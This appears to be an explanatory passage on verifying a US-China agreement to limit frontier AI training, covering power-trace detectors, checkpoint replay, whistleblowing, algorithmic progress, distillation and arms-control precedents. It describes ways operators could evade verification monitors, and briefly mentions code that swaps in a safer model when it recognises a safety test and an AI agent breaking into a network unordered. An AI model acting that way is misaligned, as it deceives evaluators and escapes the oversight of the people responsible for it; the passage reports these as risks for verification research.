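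The pattern of a chip's power use over time is more informative. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the patterns of permitted activity (answering users' requests or sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

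Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, used labelled examples to teach programs to recognise AI training. The programs were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but the detection rate fell as low as 43% when operators disguised the training in ways the programs had not encountered. An extra test in one of the studies restored the rate to at least 98%.

Kimpson's method doesn't require anyone to predict how training will be disguised, but it relies on honest recordings of the permitted work. When training made up just 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Running some training openly as a test did not reveal the fault, because the monitor still flagged nearly all of the open training.

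False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If every chip in a 29,000-chip data centre raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 79,000 a day. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together. That could work, because a hidden frontier run would occupy thousands of chips at once, but the trial used only one chip and a very small model, so it could not test this. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat it.

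### The people who would know

Large AI projects employ many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it, compared with 18% for a team of 20.

Real employees don't decide independently, because they share the same loyalties and fear of punishment. Biopreparat's vast workforce kept its secret from the West for about fifteen years.

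Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make whistleblowing safer. Operators would have to send staff regularly to an office secured by the verifier. All visits would be the same length, so an employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could say whether a declaration was accurate without handing over any code. Financial rewards may also help; the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

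Interviews can expose people who are trying to hide something, because false accounts may contradict each other. The two sides could protect commercial secrets by agreeing on the permitted questions in advance, but this would also help a dishonest operator rehearse answers.

Intelligence agencies don't need permission from the country they are watching, and nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from them. But publishing the evidence may expose a source, and other governments may not believe an accusation without it. Companies that guard their models better against theft will also make it harder for foreign agencies to check what they are doing.

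AI could weaken all three layers. As it takes over more programming and research, a secret project will need fewer people who could reveal it. Someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre, but an electrician may not know what the chips are for.

### Repeating part of a training run

A verifier can test a declared training run without taking possession of the model. The method relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at intervals during training. One version would work like this:

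1. During training, the operator gives the verifier a hash of each checkpoint, the training data and the code. This prevents the operator from changing them later.
2. The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
3. The operator loads the files for those intervals onto a small cluster of computers that both sides guard. The verifier makes sure that the computers are sound, and the operator controls what information leaves the room.
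4. The cluster repeats the training from one checkpoint and compares the result with the next.
5. The verifier learns only whether the two match.

If the operator faked 100 of the run's 1,000 intervals, repeating 30 intervals gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. That takes 3% of the original computing, or about 870 H100s for 100 days in the example above. If only one interval is fake, the chance of finding it is 3%.

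This kind of test could ease the conflict between transparency and security in Coe and Vaynman's model, because inspectors would learn little beyond whether the operator was complying. According to a Lawfare article, related cryptographic techniques would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing secrets.

The test has several gaps. Chips may round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat might exploit. An operator could also splice together pieces of different training runs, leaving so few false joins that random checks would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues propose testing every interval for such joins with methods that need little computation, and requiring the operator to use a random starting point and data order that the verifier can check.

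A random data order does not work for reinforcement learning in which a model generates its own training data as it learns, which developers now use widely to train reasoning models. Malicious code is another risk. For example, a program could swap in a safer model whenever it recognised a safety test. Most importantly, repeating declared work does not reveal training that the operator kept secret, so the verifier would still have to account for the chips.

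### Three approaches that need each other

In November 2026, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere described three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). The six layers do not fit neatly into these categories, but the categories may still be useful for comparison.

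Oversight uses people to inspect sites and records or question staff. It could start soonest, but it may reveal the most secrets, and it needs a cooperative host, as the visits to Russian biological sites showed. Proof uses calculations, such as repeating part of a training run, to support a specific claim. It can reveal very little beyond whether the claim holds, but both sides must first agree on the exact claim. Infrastructure means equipment in or around the data centre, such as secure chips, taps and meters. It can monitor machines continuously and may detect undeclared work, but it takes years to develop and install.

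Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. They also discuss how to do research that both countries would trust, which matters because neither is likely to accept a device developed only by the other.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, and that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues, however, expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. The two views are compatible, but no government has yet made such an effort.

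Governments could start with rules they can already check. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because those would have required intrusive verification. A first AI agreement might similarly cover only the largest training runs. The drawback is that excluded activities can continue, as underground testing did for decades.

### A draft that would also restrict research

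The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a much stricter draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American export threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, so developers could not legally repeat that training, though they could go on using R1.

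The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. Their intelligence and police agencies would help locate existing chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would need 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A small unmonitored group of chips could therefore easily carry out training that required approval, but could not carry out training above the ban in a reasonable time.

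Better algorithms would let such groups do more with the same chips. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. But this ban would be much harder to check than the chip limits. Like Iran's computer models of nuclear weapons, an algorithm can be a few files on an ordinary computer, and much of the relevant research has harmless uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check such a ban, and acknowledges that research on verification could help people evade the ban or misuse the methods.

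Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the risk of human extinction worse. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Pilots in 2026

A few groups have started to build and test equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of H200s, and it also hosted the chip in Kimpson's trial. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes its results, including failures. Results from that team will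 probably be more informative than demonstrations by the developers, who have a commercial interest in the field.

Amodo also reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The companies have found it difficult to accept scrutiny even from each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

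### What governments have agreed

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue with the United States on AI. The US government did not immediately issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predicts that access and verification will be among the sensitive subjects. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw the talks as a chance to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials might well see that as a reason to disclose less.

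On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). When Xi visited the White House later that week, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

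The November U.S.-China talks had not taken place by the 17th, and there seems to be no public report of a result since then. Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

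As publicly described, neither the incident channel nor the dialogue includes verification. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without anyone ordering it to. But each government would decide what to report, and the other would have no agreed way to check.

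## Which past failures would an AI agreement face again?

No governments have yet agreed to limit AI training, so nobody knows how such an agreement would fail. But it would probably face several problems that earlier arms control efforts faced. Some limits went out of date, files spread beyond anyone's control, states refused inspections, and members could not agree to correct their own rules.

### A limit that loosens by itself

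A ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads allowed the same force in 2026 as in 2018, whereas a limit on training compute becomes looser every year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a fixed limit would permit eight times as much effective training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range for efficiency gains of roughly two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

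Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, enough to occupy about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days.

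| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Reduction after two years | Operations then needed | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7,200 |
| 2.83 times (halving every eight months) | 8 times | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 50 times | 2,500 times | 4 × 10²² | 12 |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 |

Inspectors might find 3,600 chips, but they would have little chance of finding eight, which fit in one server.

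All these estimates are uncertain, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used and tests of capability go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

In November 2026 OpenAI published new data on the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

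This does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed saving in compute. If efficiency were improving that fast, the halving time would fall from eight months to just over one, and a fixed limit would be more than two million times looser after two years.

The acceleration may not last, either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz (2026), who reports Ord's view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

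*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency alone sped up twofold, the halving time would fall from eight months to four, and a fixed limit would become 64 times looser in two years. That is close to Epoch AI's best guess.

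Erosion might be slower under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many of the efficiency gains appear only in large training runs. In its experiments, replacing an older network design with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds for frontier models, a cap on large runs would also slow the improvements that weaken it, and a small secret cluster would gain less than the table implies. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold.

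A fixed threshold also covers too many models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. Regulators would have to deal with many models that had become ordinary, while missing smaller ones that were just as capable.

### Capability added after training

A limit on training does not cover the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can let a model reason at length before it replies, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. If a model has a 5% chance of writing a working hacking tool on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, with no further training. Repeated attempts work well for hacking tools because a program can test each one automatically, but less well for tasks where wrong answers are hard to recognise.

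*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that using more computation to produce answers might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. It finds that every existing threshold regime bases its obligations on training compute and that none covers the computation used for answers.

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in thinking time. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Inspectors could also watch for heavy use. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if a dangerous result takes thousands of chips, it may be feasible only in data centres that inspectors already monitor.

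### Can negotiators keep a limit current?

States could lower the limit on a schedule. Dividing it by eight every two years would keep its effect constant if the eight-month estimate were right. But Epoch AI's range implies a factor from 4 to 2,500 over two years, so the parties would need experts to keep measuring the rate. Each cut would also require inspectors to monitor smaller groups of chips. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, expects the approach to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model. Scheduled cuts would therefore keep a compute limit useful for longer, perhaps by years, but not indefinitely.

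Another option is to limit something closer to capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure. Companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. These limits would not loosen as training methods improved, because better methods lower the loss.

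In reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own figures but noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. This stage can make a large difference to capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica adds that Anthropic thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

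Mowshowitz warns that companies split text into units differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. A government would presumably be even less willing to give a rival that information.

### When a copy gets out

AI capabilities can spread by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones, so it never needs the stronger model's weights. In an early example described by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Its developers had full access to the stronger model, whereas a customer of a hosted model usually sees only text and learns less from each answer.

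*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distillation could keep a capable model below a compute threshold. A rule could count the teacher model's training compute too, but inspectors would have to find out where the training data came from.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. White House officials then publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in September the US government issued a cybersecurity warning about distillation, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The administration reportedly considered action against Chinese open models, but American technology companies objected, and by September the administration had taken none. It had also exempted those models from its unpublished framework for frontier AI, which the Center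 for American Progress calls a licensing system in practice.

The accusations don't show how much distillation contributed to Chinese models, since Chinese companies also have capable researchers. But the episode suggests that a government can do little about a model once the weights are public and the country's own companies want to use it.

The other route is theft of the weights. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips and in saved checkpoints. A developer that wanted to keep a forbidden copy could extract one more easily than an outside thief could. Barnett bases this on how easily someone could copy the weights and does not cite an actual theft of a frontier model. But limited sharing failed in 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone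 posted them online within about a week.

A rule that governments enforce only after training may come too late. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. If inspectors discovered a prohibited model, they would have to watch every place that could run it. Daley writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that discovery at this stage "provides information, not a warning". Daley wants continuous evidence during training, a rapid challenge procedure, and penalties that increase in steps, such as closer inspection followed by loss of market access.

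The Iran deal allowed 24 days to settle a dispute over access. An AI agreement would need a much faster procedure, because 24 days is almost a quarter of a 100-day training run, and the developer could save a usable checkpoint in that time.

AI is still easier to control than gun files or bacteria in one respect. A model can't be copied before it is trained, and training a frontier model takes months and thousands of chips. A thief also falls behind when the leading developers train better models. Under a cap, however, the leaders would stop advancing and the copiers could catch up, so negotiators would need to set the cap at a level of capability that they could tolerate many others having.

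### Spying, secrecy and doubt

Coe and Vaynman argued that inspections good enough to detect cheating may expose a state's vulnerabilities. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks AI could make this problem self-reinforcing. His example is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let the other side monitor it.

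Suppose China fears that monitoring will reveal more than whether it is complying. Routine reports, taken together, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures could show how reliable the country's computing is. American analysts could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI. China therefore restricts what it provides, which leaves the United States less sure that China is complying. American opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase China's fear of spying. The same would happen with the roles reversed. Better analysis can make the problem worse, because software that detects a hidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless data.

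Daley presents this as a warning and documents no negotiation that went through the whole cycle. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring in the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But missile bases are separate from the rest of the economy, while one data centre may serve banks, scientists and intelligence agencies.

The cycle should be weakest when inspectors ask a narrow question. They can check a declared training run by repeating part of it, which can confirm the declaration and reveal little else. Daley's warning matters most when they search for undeclared runs, because they then need chip inventories, power records and perhaps access to military sites.

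Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The designers of a monitoring system would specify what it could reveal besides whether a country was complying, and test whether repeated queries leaked more than that. The inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile government.

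Daley also wants both sides to test possible ways of cheating before opponents can use them to block a deal. They would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who funded the work and have other teams repeat it. A panel that both governments trusted would handle the most sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they are. He expects these steps to slow the cycle but not stop it, partly because checking for leaks is itself a form of monitoring.

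### Three inspections or seven

Even with better tests, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year. Washington wanted seven, down from about twenty a few years earlier. Better seismology justified part of that reduction.

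If one of ten suspicious tremors in a year was a secret test, inspecting three sites at random would have had a 30% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would have had a 70% chance. With a hundred suspicious tremors, the chances would have been 3% and 7%. Scientists could estimate the number of tremors, but they could not say whether a 30% risk of discovery would deter Moscow or whether Washington should accept it. Daley says that three and seven inspections were both political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate.

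Besides the gap between three and seven, the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests.

Opponents of a wider ban could also exploit real technical problems. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Critics assumed this would be easy and said any remaining risk was unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity secretly and contain the blast. Daley, drawing on political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, observes that neither side's standard followed from the science.

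Under an AI agreement, governments would likewise have to decide how large a hidden training run they needed to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. A monitoring system that would probably notice 29,000 secret chips might miss 290. Whether that is adequate depends on what the smaller cluster could train, which experts dispute, and on how much risk each government will accept. This problem is worse for AI than for nuclear testing, because a country could measure the effects of a small nuclear explosion, but developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

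### Rules that nobody can change

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five arrangements and concluded that agreements must adapt to technical change. Several agreements can't do so easily. Russia used the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule to block additions to the arrangement's lists. The commission that handled disputes under New START also worked by consensus, and it stopped meeting after October 2021. Without updates, a compute limit would soon be out of date, whereas a warhead limit could still work for a while.

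Majority voting would help. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board of 35 countries, which has 13 seats for those with advanced nuclear technology, can decide by vote. But the United States and China would probably refuse to let other countries outvote them on AI.

Having the threshold fall automatically on a set date, unless the members agreed to keep it, might be more realistic because a veto could not block the change. The Iran deal used this method for sanctions. Once a party had formally complained, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia, China and Iran disputed that this was legal, which shows that an automatic rule can get around a veto without making governments accept the result.

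Countries that refuse to join might be less of a problem for an AI agreement at first. Barnett thinks an agreement could start with the United States and China, which lead AI development and could bring in their allies. Few companies make advanced chips, so suppliers could refuse to sell to a country that stayed outside. This advantage would shrink if more countries learned to make the chips or trained their own frontier models.

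States also find it hard to add verification to a treaty they have already signed. Talks on a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, and although members are discussing verification again, they have not agreed on a system. Nuclear inspectors did gain wider powers through the Additional Protocol. But they already had an organisation, a budget and routine access to nuclear plants, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme had just shown that their existing powers were too weak.

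### Sign early or verify first?

These precedents seem to favour settling verification before anyone signs. But states might then wait many years for any agreement while AI keeps advancing. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that the technology may change considerably during negotiations. They think it may be too early for limits on military AI and suggest confidence-building measures first.

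The Center for American Progress likewise proposes first steps that need no inspectors, including an emergency line, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", regular talks and a promise to publish research on controlling AI. A country could take these steps without losing much even if the other side cheated.

Supporters of early agreements can also point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors but still supports a norm against biological weapons. A similar norm for AI might lead governments to hide reckless projects, and secrecy would make those projects slower and more expensive.

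This comparison is weaker for a limit on training. The United States had already given up biological weapons and believed it had little to lose if others cheated, whereas neither the United States nor China has given up advanced AI. People also considered deliberate infection wrong long before 1972. A rule against training above 10²⁶ operations doesn't have that moral force, particularly if the number keeps changing.

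The 1963 treaty offers a middle course, since it banned only the tests that each side could detect without inspectors. From 1976, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the verification methods that the comprehensive test ban adopted in 1996. States could similarly start by reporting their largest training runs while engineers from both sides test stronger checks. Daley warns that testing these checks can't take twenty years and suggests short cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. The agreement should also include voting rules and revision dates from the start, because each side has more reason to accept them before it knows whom they will favour.

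### Would the leader accept a limit?

All this assumes both rivals want restraint. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could escape retaliation. If the first country to build much more powerful AI could gain a lasting advantage, the leader would have little reason to warn its rival or slow down. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the gain from cheating would be very large, so inspectors would have to see much more before a deal could hold.

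The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed a related worry on 8 September 2026 when he said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." If this is the real obstacle, verification could help by letting each side see whether the other had stopped, but not if the American government wanted to keep going whatever China did.

AI that speeds up AI research makes a decisive lead easier to imagine. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expect that unless there is a deliberate slowdown, a leading company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI by the end of 2027. The first company to reach that point might widen its lead every month, but others might copy its models or methods through distillation or theft. Such copying would make an agreement harder to enforce, but it would also make a lead harder to keep and so reduce the reward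 for racing.

The country that is ahead in a technology may also fear it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders may worry most about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control, which could threaten the Communist Party's rule. If the American and Chinese governments both believed such a model would endanger them whoever built it, the country that is ahead would also have a reason to accept limits.
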